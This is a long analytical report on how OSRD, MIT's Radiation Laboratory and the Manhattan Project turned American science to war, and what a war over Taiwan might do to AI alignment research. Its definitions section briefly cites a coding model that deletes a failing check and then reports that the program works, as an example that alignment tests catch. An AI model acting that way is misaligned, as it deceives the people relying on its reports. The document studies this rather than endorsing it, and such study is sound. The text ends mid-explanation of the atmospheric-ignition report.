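# How past wars turned civilian science to military goals, and what that suggests for AI research in a war over Taiwan

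## The question and the background it needs

During the Second World War, and again through much of the Cold War, the United States government brought civilian scientists into military work. Some moved to new laboratories, while others stayed at their universities and took up new topics under contract. Redirection here means a shift of researchers, money, equipment or topics from civilian to military aims. It can happen through orders, contracts, persuasion or a scientist's own choice.

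Four American programmes supply most of the historical record. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that organised American war research from June 1941. Its weapons branch, the National Defense Research Committee, had started a year earlier. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, with money from the committee and then from OSRD. The lab was the centre of American wartime radar research from late 1940 to the end of 1945. The Manhattan Project grew from OSRD's research on nuclear fission, passed to the Army in 1942 and built the first atomic bombs, two of which the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. From 1962, ARPA's Information Processing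 Techniques Office (IPTO) was the main funder of American research on artificial intelligence.

The question is whether a war over Taiwan would move AI research toward military capability and, as a result, shrink research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. No such war has happened as of December 2026, so every statement about its effects is an inference.

### Two claims, not one

This report distinguishes three kinds of AI research. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. An example is a test that catches a coding model deleting a failing check and then reporting that the program works. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for any purpose, from picking out ships in blurred satellite images to writing better poems. Assurance research is work to show that a particular system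 performs reliably and within its limits. For example, an engineer might measure how often a drone's recognition software mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry in fog, then set a minimum visibility for relying on it.

Assurance and alignment overlap only in part, and the difference could matter a lot in wartime. An army has strong reasons to want weapons that work as specified, so it would probably keep paying for assurance. It has weaker and less immediate reasons to fund research on whether a future general-purpose model will pursue goals of its own. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies use "safety" to mean alignment or even capabilities, and that this loose usage helps unproven systems enter military service. Assurance in their sense starts from a threshold of acceptable harm that society has set beforehand. They draw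 on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Governments have not agreed on such a number for AI. Because "AI safety" can mean either assurance or alignment, a wartime budget line with that name could grow while alignment research shrank, if all the money went to assurance.

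The first claim is that AI research would turn toward military capability, and the second is that alignment research would shrink as a result. The first can be true without the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 AI researchers, 300 of whom work on alignment. If war moves 3,000 people from consumer products to defence contracts, much of the field has been redirected, but all 300 still work on alignment. If the military also brings 2,000 newcomers into the field, the alignment share falls from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, even though no one has left. Or the 300 may stay but lose half their computing time to defence customers, and so do less research. "Shrink" can therefore refer to people, share or output, and these can move in different directions.

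Alignment research is in something of a race with capabilities research, so a war that slowed capabilities more than alignment could leave the world better prepared even if both declined. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an undated forum post, comes closer than most writing on Taiwan to stating the whole problem. It predicts that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off chips, and that if governments came to treat AI as a matter of national security during the fighting, there would be "little room for safety research". The post is openly speculative and gives the second prediction a single sentence. More usefully, it observes that a war might start for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, whether research was redirected would depend on whether leaders came to believe AI could decide the war, and they might not.

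### Four channels

Redirection can reach a research field through money, people, secrecy and equipment.

A funder that offers large contracts for one kind of problem can redirect research without forbidding other work, because researchers rewrite their proposals and their students learn the new topic. When experienced researchers leave for war laboratories, they also stop training successors in their old fields. Secrecy can cut researchers off from their readers even if they stay where they are. One form is compartmentalisation, which limits each worker's knowledge to what their task requires. Another is the secrecy order, by which a patent office forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and withholds the patent. Governments can also impose priority claims, which determine who gets scarce equipment first. In the 1940s these applied to metals and electronic parts, and in AI they would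 apply to chips.

Alignment research looks exposed to all four, though probably not equally. Much of its funding comes from private donors and from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and a defence budget does not directly control either. Equipment is more worrying, because alignment experiments need the same chips as other AI work but bring in little revenue, which puts them in a weak position when chips are scarce. Secrecy could also do damage, since outside researchers cannot check a model they are not allowed to see.

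### Taiwan in late 2026

Taiwan matters to AI largely because of one company. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025, according to *Research and Development* in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which AI requires, at about 90 per cent. American intelligence agencies expect that a conflict between the US and China over Taiwan would majorly disrupt US access to semiconductor technology, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A war there would threaten the equipment that AI research depends on, regardless of any decisions about research priorities.

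The dispute over Taiwan is much older than its chip industry. The Nationalist government lost the Chinese Civil War and moved to the island in 1949. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but claims it as Chinese territory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains that China prefers peaceful unification but reserves the right to use force. Short of war, China applies steady pressure through air incursions and coast guard patrols.

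Much of the public discussion has focused on 2027. The date goes back to March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, warned Congress that China's build-up could threaten Taiwan within six years. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told the military to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. Readiness differs from intention, though the two have been easy to confuse. General Ronald Clark, who helped prepare Davidson's testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, still treats 2027 as a deadline for his own forces' preparedness, not as a forecast, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

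Over the past year, US officials have come to see a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 as less likely. Late in 2025, the Pentagon believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). In March 2026, the intelligence agencies judged that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and no "fixed timeline" for unification. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, noted that this fits poorly with the common reading of Burns's remark. By October, officials speaking anonymously thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives their main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has set back military readiness and left only two active officials, including Xi, on a Central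 Military Commission that once had seven. China's leaders also want to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

Some people go further and think the danger itself is exaggerated. *Strait war risk exaggerated* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that Michael DeSombre, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, said investors were "overpricing the risk". In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) notes that the government is expanding an airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen and building new high-speed railways in Fujian, the Chinese province that faces Taiwan, and argues that a state about to fight would not invest there. This evidence is suggestive at best, since troops can use airports and railways too. DeSombre's reassurance also deserves somewhat less weight, because reassuring people is part of a diplomat's job.

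The warnings mostly concern the years after 2027. The officials in The Straits Times story expect Beijing to consider force more seriously if Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which champions a separate identity for the island, wins a fourth term in 2028. One of them said that the year would then become "pretty sporty". A fourth term has since become more likely. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the party won ten of the 22 top local posts in the elections of 28 November, up from five in 2022. *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes a warning from Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, that China could "launch something major" after the 2028 vote. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who holds Davidson's old command, said that Chinese confidence was growing. *China’s Confidence It Can Take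 Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) gives his figures of more than 30 new warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. A commander who wants more weapons has an interest in such figures, just as the diplomat has an interest in calm. But Paparo also declined to treat 2027 as the date for any particular event.

So the optimists and the pessimists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Hardly any of them forecast an invasion in 2027, and they disagree about 2028 and after. War could also mean a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or the seizure of an outlying island, and the United States might or might not fight. How much AI research was redirected to military goals would depend heavily on which of these happened.

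### What history can be evidence of

The evidence comes in several kinds, with different weaknesses. Case histories of institutions can trace a decision from a committee in Washington to a laboratory, but historians have written most about the programmes that succeeded. Statistical studies of patents and papers can estimate the size of an effect, but they are least reliable where the work was secret. Funding documents record what a military agency asks for, which may differ from what it gets.

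Researchers can observe AI in wartime directly in recent conflicts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare, which has shortened development cycles from years to months. This supports the first claim, that war pulls AI toward military capability, but doesn't show whether anyone stopped doing alignment research. McGuire and Ottinger forecast the future directly in *Formosa*, estimating that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth or more of the population by 2100. AI and biological risks together account for 0.6 of a point. The estimate is a forecaster's judgement about final outcomes, and any effect on alignment research would be included in the 0.6, if it is counted at all.

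The remaining method is structured comparison, which sets past cases beside the possible war feature by feature. The limits of analogy matter most here. A historical case can show that a mechanism exists. If contracts alone once turned physics departments to radar, then redirection does not require conscription. A case can also reveal steps that people would otherwise overlook, such as deciding which laboratory got scarce parts. But it cannot show how often that mechanism operates. Four programmes from one country, all famous because they produced something, do not give the odds that a fifth would go the same way, and they are far more relevant to American research than to Chinese research.

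The second claim also has weaker historical evidence than the first. Alignment research did not exist in 1943, so there is no past case of a war shrinking it. The nearest substitutes are cases such as research on radiation hazards, where scientists also studied the dangers of what they were building while under pressure to build it quickly.

People also shape analogies to suit their purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the Manhattan Project to argue for heavy spending on domestic chip factories, which it compares to the wartime plants that enriched uranium. Khlaaf and West use the same period to argue for strict safety thresholds, which nuclear engineers worked out during an arms race. They also reject the broader parallel between nuclear weapons and AI, because they see AI as a tool for supporting or automating decisions, not as a weapon itself. These uses of the history could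 both be sound, because they concern different parts of it. Specific questions are more useful than asking whether something was like the Manhattan Project. For both the wartime project and a frontier lab, we can ask who controls the money, whether the scientists can refuse, and what the secrecy rules stop them from learning.

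## How OSRD and the Radiation Laboratory turned American science to war

In the spring of 1940 the United States had no agency that could put university scientists to work on weapons. The Army and Navy had laboratories, but few leading researchers wanted to work in them, and routine testing was likely to crowd out the laboratories' research during a war. The National Academy of Sciences could offer advice, but its research council lacked funds. Outside agriculture, the federal government paid for very little research at universities or companies. Within three years a single civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), was spending more than $140 million a year on such research, and most American physicists were working on military problems.

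The people who ran this effort also wrote much of its history. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, wrote the administrative history. Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968) is the official account, first published in 1946 with a foreword by OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) used the contracts in the National Archives, but they relied partly on participants' accounts to describe how the agency worked. They warn that some of these participants had policy agendas. Bush, for example, wanted the government to keep funding science after the war. Such agendas have little bearing on the contract totals but matter more for claims about how willingly everyone cooperated.

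### Buying research by contract

Bush was an electrical engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation, and chaired the federal committee for research on flight. He wanted a similar committee for other kinds of weapons. He had the support of MIT president Karl Compton, Harvard president James Conant and Frank Jewett, who led both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy. On 12 June 1940, as the German army was advancing through France, Bush took a one-page proposal for it to President Franklin Roosevelt. Three days later Roosevelt signed the letters appointing members of the National Defense Research Committee. According to Baxter, Conant agreed to serve after asking Bush "Is it real?" and "Are you to head the committee?"

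The new committee had eight members, no laboratories, and money from the president's discretionary budget. Almost at once, it made the radical decision to pay others for research instead of doing its own. Earlier attempts at large-scale federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, but the approaching war forced a decision.

The committee then had to find out what the military wanted and what the universities could do. An Army general supplied three lists of research projects a week before the committee formally existed, and the Navy gave similar information. Compton listed the work under way in government laboratories, looking especially for research that they would probably cut back to make room for production. Meanwhile Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their facilities and scientific staff. Conant asked fifty that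 had extensive facilities for advanced research which of their current projects might be useful in war. By early August Bush's assistant had compiled the replies into a directory that became known as "the Bible".

Ideas for projects could come from the armed services, an Allied government or OSRD's own specialist sections. A section turned each idea into a plan with a possible contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted at weekly meetings and Bush made the final decision, on the spot if the request was urgent. His first condition was that a project would help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it had a better chance of being ready in time. Officers sat on the committee, and the services attached at least one officer to each project, but OSRD could act without a military request, as it did when it backed the Dukw, an amphibious lorry in which the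 services had shown no interest.

The contracts were short and loose. A contractor agreed to study a problem and report by a set date, and the scientists chose their own methods. A typical contract might run for six months, and it was informally understood that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. The committee could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, which let the laboratory start weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. On 29 August 1940 the committee approved chemistry contracts with 19 institutions, and work was well under way by the start of the September term. At a meeting that October, the chemist Linus Pauling heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in breathing equipment. After several days' thought, he realised that oxygen is far more magnetic than other common gases, and he designed a device that used the difference.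 His university, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), then developed it under contract.

OSRD also paid overhead, the building and administrative costs that a research project adds to. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives rates of 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. These generous terms made it worthwhile for institutions to lend out their best people.

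Patents caused more trouble. Under the committee's first clause, later called the "short form", the government alone decided whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign because they had built their expertise with their own money and feared that the government might license their inventions to competitors but not to them. After long negotiations, the committee offered a "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free, permanent licence for military use. The committee had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get it. It kept the short form for medical research and for big university programmes such as radar, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff. Many firms that contributed to OSRD's malaria research never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the short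 form.

### Competing for people and materials

Manpower limited OSRD much more than money did. Its leaders ranked projects to decide which got scarce materials and elite scientists, and radar, nuclear fission and penicillin came near the top. OSRD often had to go through other agencies for materials. For example, when drug companies needed equipment to make penicillin, OSRD's medical branch asked the War Production Board to help them get it.

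Keeping scientists out of the Army was harder. Conant arranged for the first draft of the 1940 conscription bill to defer all physicists, chemists, doctors and dentists, along with students training for those professions, but the military insisted on dropping this provision. The law Congress passed gave a blanket deferment only to ministers of religion and divinity students, and some 6,800 local boards decided everyone else's case separately. At first this caused OSRD few problems. By the end of 1942 it had supported deferment requests for 3,602 scientific and technical workers, and the boards had granted all but sixteen. In October 1942 Bush proposed a national list of reserved scientists. He waited four months for an answer, but the list was in operation by spring 1943.

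In February 1944, with the invasion of France approaching and the Army short of infantry, Roosevelt told the draft boards to review all deferments of men under 26. This hit the Rad Lab especially hard, because 290 of its 925 male employees with staff ratings were under 26. The Massachusetts director of conscription announced he would refuse deferment to at least fifty of the lab's radar experts. Compton protested to the War Department that one high-priority project had nineteen researchers, seventeen of them under 26, and that probably fewer than a dozen other people in the world could do the work. OSRD saved the reserved list in May, with support from the War Department.

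During the war, OSRD and its contractors requested 9,766 deferments and lost only 64 of the men to the draft. These figures come from OSRD's own personnel office, and Baxter points out that they omit many able young men for whom OSRD did not request deferments because their cases looked hopeless, as well as others it avoided hiring. Hundreds of scientists, if not thousands, joined the armed services when OSRD could have used them.

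### How much of American science moved

OSRD and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941, $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. By mid-1946 the total was over $536 million, across more than 2,500 contracts. Before the war, all American universities together had spent about $30 million a year on research, according to Time magazine. In 1942–43, OSRD spent that much every eleven weeks on average.

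The money was also concentrated in a few universities. MIT received 23 per cent of OSRD's research spending, almost all of it for radar, and Caltech received nearly 17 per cent, almost all of it for rockets. The ten largest university contractors together received 61.5 per cent, while the ten largest companies received 12.5 per cent. The committee had deliberately limited its demands on industry at first because it expected the government to need companies for weapons production.

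By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war, OSRD's research already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. These much-quoted figures come from Stewart, who based "top" on *American Men of Science*, a biographical directory that, as Time explained, marked leading researchers with asterisks. He probably counted only the starred scientists, who were an elite. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Starred Scientists* (1946) listed only 23 of the college's alumni across all sciences, including one who had graduated in 1853. The scientists "involved" also did not necessarily work full time, since someone might have kept a professorship and advised on a single contract.

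The rest of the profession seems to have followed about a year later. Time's 1942 article *Science Hush Hushed* reported that nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that the leaders of the field took up war work before the country was at war and most of their colleagues did so after. That order fits how OSRD recruited. The government had spent $1.5 million on a punch-card register of 690,000 scientific and specialised workers, which was invaluable for finding, say, a scientist who spoke Italian, but OSRD seldom needed it to find its key people. Its recruiters already knew the outstanding researchers in each field and found the promising younger ones through them.

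### What American science gave up

Nearly all this money went to applied research. Conant explained that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that once the crisis had come, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Bush agreed. In *Yankee Scientist*, a wartime profile in Time, he described OSRD's only job as shortening the war. OSRD did fund fundamental work on fission, where the possible benefit was enormous, before handing the programme to the Army in 1943. The Rad Lab also did some fundamental research because its engineers needed the results.

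Other basic research suffered badly. *Time* reported in 1942 that the study of the atom, until then the chief interest of physicists, had "come to a stop". The physicist Edward Condon said the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medical research. Work on the giant telescope at Palomar in California stopped because its technicians had moved to military jobs. Scientific journals had shrunk by as much as half, and *Time* expected them to shrink further because much of what they were printing dated from a year earlier.

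University teaching lost staff and equipment. OSRD first planned to let scientists work in their own laboratories, which most of them preferred. Its chemists tried for months to avoid building central laboratories, but found they could not share advances quickly enough while scattered across the country. As OSRD shifted to large centres, universities released staff and then searched for substitutes. Military trainees filled their classrooms and dormitories. Teaching apparatus became so hard to get that the American Association of Physics Teachers campaigned for higher priority in obtaining it, according to the association's own history.

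The damage to doctoral training would have taken longer to show, because scientists take so long to train. The chemist Frank Whitmore told Bush in December 1940 that producing a chemist took about ten years, while machine tools could make great progress in a couple of years. Time's *Technical Deferment* quotes a Glasgow vice-chancellor who drew on British experience to warn Americans that "you cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist". The historian Stone writes that the war raised the status of American science but also "decimated the field", and that in 1947 Bush was telling President Truman how fragile it was. Bush had a motive to stress the losses, since they strengthened the case for federal funding. But the thin journals and idle cyclotrons were reported during the war, before the argument over funding had really begun.

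The effects on medicine were more mixed. OSRD's medical branch shifted research from peacetime problems to soldiers' needs. Its largest division worked on malaria, which was disappearing from the United States by the early 1930s but was common where American troops were fighting. The programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and produced chloroquine, which came too late for the war but transformed malaria treatment afterwards. Civilians also gained from mass-produced penicillin. It is much harder to say what they lost, because nobody can list the treatments that the same researchers would have found in peacetime. In 2021 Gross and Sampat still described the harm a crisis does to fields outside its focus as an open question.

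While basic physics was shrinking, OSRD expanded work close to what is now called assurance research. It found that soldiers who tested new equipment without help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. It therefore sent scientists to the front, partly to stop commanders from using devices for jobs they had not been designed for. On this evidence, a wartime funder will pay to check equipment it is about to use and will postpone questions that can wait. Alignment research on AI models already in military service might therefore keep its support, while research on models that do not exist yet seems more likely to be halted, like the physics that stopped in 1942.

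### The Radiation Laboratory

A radar set sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. The pulse travels about 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns in that time comes from something 164 yards away. The operator needs a narrow beam to find the object's direction. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter, so a one-metre dish gives a beam about six degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. An earlier British set used 1.5-metre waves, which would need a dish 15 metres across to produce the same beam, too large for any night fighter to carry.

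By 1940 several countries had radar that worked on longer wavelengths, but American researchers had no vacuum tube that could produce strong enough pulses of microwaves, the waves of about 10 centimetres or less. The lack of such a tube was holding up the committee's microwave section, led by Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer with a private laboratory. British physicists at Birmingham had already built one, the cavity magnetron, which was powerful enough to make microwave radar practical.

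Britain was at first reluctant to share such secrets with a neutral country. Its scientific envoy, the physiologist Archibald Hill, reached Washington in May 1940 without permission to disclose anything, and went home to argue for a change. The fall of France led Britain to change its policy. In late summer a mission led by Sir Henry Tizard, a government scientific adviser, arrived with a black box of blueprints and an offer to exchange everything. The American side also needed clearance, which the Army and then the Navy gave in mid-September. On the last weekend of that month, two of the British scientists showed a magnetron to members of Loomis's section at his house. Baxter called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores".

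On 18 October the section recommended a laboratory at MIT, which was near both the sea and an airport and already had nearly twenty people with microwave experience. Work began on 10 November with about twenty scientists, though MIT did not have a signed contract until February. The name "Radiation Laboratory" was meant as a disguise. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester, and Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, helped to recruit physicists. Many were nuclear physicists who had never worked on radar, but those who had built cyclotrons knew how to handle the powerful radio equipment that the machines run on.

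On 4 January 1941, the laboratory's microwave radar on an MIT roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river. Its first attempts to detect aircraft failed, but by 7 February it had followed a small plane for two and a half miles. In March a radar in an aircraft detected other planes five miles away. The laboratory nearly ran out of money that July because Congress was late in passing its spending bills. MIT's trustees guaranteed half a million dollars for the salaries of key staff, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million.

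The laboratory's original task was to build a radar that night fighters could use to intercept German bombers. After the Battle of Britain, submarines were the more urgent problem. The staff found that the same equipment could detect a surfaced submarine from three miles away, and they adapted it for ships and patrol planes. On 1 April 1942 an American bomber carrying one of the laboratory's hand-built sets found a U-boat eleven miles away and attacked it. Another group built a radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns automatically. In tests it located targets to within 20 yards in range and six hundredths of a degree in angle. Two of these sets went to the besieged Allied beachhead at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944. On the second night the sets were in use, the gunners shot down about half of a formation of twelve bombers.

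The Radiation Laboratory's staff grew from 450 to more than 1,700 during 1942 and eventually to about 4,000. By 1945 the staff came from 69 academic institutions, and only one MIT professor sat on the laboratory's steering committee. As the basic technology matured, much of the work shifted to engineering, production and deployment, and companies sent engineers to learn how to manufacture each device. OSRD's radar division spent $141 million and developed about 150 systems. By July 1945 the armed services had received $3 billion worth of radar, and OSRD had helped to develop more than half of it.

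The laboratory closed at the end of 1945. Bush wrote in January 1946 that most OSRD scientists had returned to their peacetime research and to training students. A few stayed at MIT, which turned part of the laboratory into a permanent electronics research centre. Before dispersing, the staff began writing up what they had learned in some 28 volumes, which a commercial publisher started to release in 1947. Library readers could then study a subject that had been secret two years before. The Library of Congress holds tens of thousands of OSRD's other papers, some of which the government declassified only later, according to the library's guide *Technical Reports and Standards*.

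The return to civilian life was incomplete, however. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the laboratory left behind a new electronics industry that had skilled people and factories, and whose main customer was the military. The Radiation Laboratory also made large central laboratories a normal way to do science.

### Orders or choice

No American law obliged scientists to work for OSRD. Bush and Conant favoured a national service act under which, in Conant's view, a competent authority should decide whether a young scientist went to the laboratory or the front, rather than the scientist himself. Congress never passed such an act. Bush and Conant's complaints are better evidence of how little power they had over scientists than the official history's warm words about partnership, because people who wanted more power had no reason to understate what they had.

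The timing also supports this, since most of the leading physicists had joined by October 1941, when the country was at peace and deferments were easy to get. Many were probably too old for the Army to want anyway. Companies could refuse contracts, and some did until the terms improved. Persuasion by respected colleagues also mattered a lot. When Conant and another eminent chemist asked Werner Bachmann of the University of Michigan to work on explosives, his heart sank, but he agreed. Within a year he had developed a process that saved the government more than $100 million.

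Younger men had less choice. After Pearl Harbor, a 24-year-old physicist who turned down war research could expect a call from his draft board. Many scientists preferred to enlist, so the laboratory was not the only respectable option, but continuing one's old research was seldom realistic. Conant thought that having friends and relatives in danger made people "outdo themselves". Those who joined gave up control over what they studied. As Baxter put it, OSRD's scientists "were hired to hit an assigned target", though they had a good deal of freedom in how to hit it.

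Germany gave its scientists more orders than the United States did but got less from them, at least early in the war. It drafted thousands of them, and in 1940 Hitler stopped basic research on radar for two years. But it left many university scientists at their peacetime work, because its leaders expected to win quickly with the weapons they had and thought this research would be useful to industry afterwards. Baxter, writing as the victors' official historian, may overstate the contrast with the American system. Still, the German case suggests that how far a government redirects its scientists depends partly on how long it expects to fight. Conant told his colleagues in 1941 to plan for a war of four years or more. Germany began to draw its academic scientists into war research only in 1942, when its hopes of a short war had faded.

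## The Manhattan Project: secrecy, safety research and dissent

The Manhattan Project is the closest historical test of how research on a technology's dangers fares in a crash weapons programme. Its staff handled materials that could kill them within weeks. For a time, its theorists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the bomb worked, governments would have a new way to destroy cities. People inside the project studied all three dangers, but put far more work into some than others.

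### A short and very large effort

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. American work on a bomb started slowly. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts about half a year with no serious government involvement, then three years of minor commitment that cost only $15 million in all. The crash programme began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves of the Army took over research that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had been managing. His teams tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in what was called the Trinity test. American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August.

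Ord puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about nine days of American war spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945, based on the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, while the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives $2.2 billion. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and items. Employment peaked in June 1944 at just over 125,000, about one in 500 working Americans. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on the project in all.

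Most of the money went to factories for separating uranium and making plutonium. Research took only about 8 per cent, and Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists. More money could not have added many more, because the supply was nearly fixed and radar work needed the same people. Safety calculations therefore took up the time of a few theorists whom the weapon designers also wanted. Although scientists were scarce, they were not in charge. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves thought their work crucial but saw it as one critical component among many.

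### From self-censorship to secrecy by law

The physicists began the secrecy themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and had given his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it out of print. In early 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish work on the subject. Fermi disagreed but accepted a majority vote against publication. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

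Withholding became more organised in 1940. That May the physicist Louis Turner, at Szilard's request, held back a letter outlining how to make the element later named plutonium. *Physical Review* then printed a paper on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and scientists working on fission protested. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on fission. If the committee thought a paper had military value, it asked the author to delay publication. No law required editors or authors to comply. Journals recorded when each paper arrived, so its authors could still claim priority later. The paper announcing plutonium reached *Physical Review* in early 1941 but did not appear until 1946.

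It is hard to tell how much this self-censorship achieved. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite was good at slowing neutrons, which a reactor has to do. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Ord writes that the silence also alerted the Soviets, who realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists vanished from the journals.

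Groves replaced these requests with a strict rule of compartmentalisation, which caused a dispute at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The Army first planned to make the scientists officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists from the Rad Lab, objected, and the Army never carried out the plan. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, also argued that people working on connected problems had to talk to each other. Groves reluctantly allowed a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff. In effect, the Army isolated the laboratory from the outside but let its scientists speak fairly freely inside it.

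At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the rule itself created a danger. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, later described how a colleague visited the uranium plants there and found workers storing uranium solution in ways that could start a chain reaction. The staff had been told too little to know that much smaller amounts of uranium are dangerous in solution, because water slows neutrons. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people running it knew how it worked, and the officers relented. Feynman liked to polish his stories, but Los Alamos did send him to check the plants. The Army relaxed its secrecy because it would have lost the uranium in an accident.

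After the war Congress wrote into law the secrecy that scientists had begun in wartime as a favour between colleagues, and it lasted for decades. Groves had already published an official account, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945 to mark which facts scientists could discuss. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called "restricted data". This covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a professor with no government contract, until the commission released it. A court could impose a death sentence for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended one. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012)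 describes how the commission's first leaders tried several times to rewrite these rules completely. They failed, largely because of the first Soviet bomb test, the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, and the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth, perhaps hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could make the neighbouring air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The group also worried that hydrogen in the oceans could fuse. Oppenheimer took the question so seriously that he travelled to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the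 project's Chicago laboratory, at his holiday home. Compton recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, soon estimated that the chance was very low. The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test. They reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The layer gains energy from fusion, at a rate that depends on the number of nitrogen nuclei, how often they meet at a given temperature, how likely they are to react when they meet, and how much energy each reaction releases. It loses energy mainly through electrons, which give off X-rays as nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to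 these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

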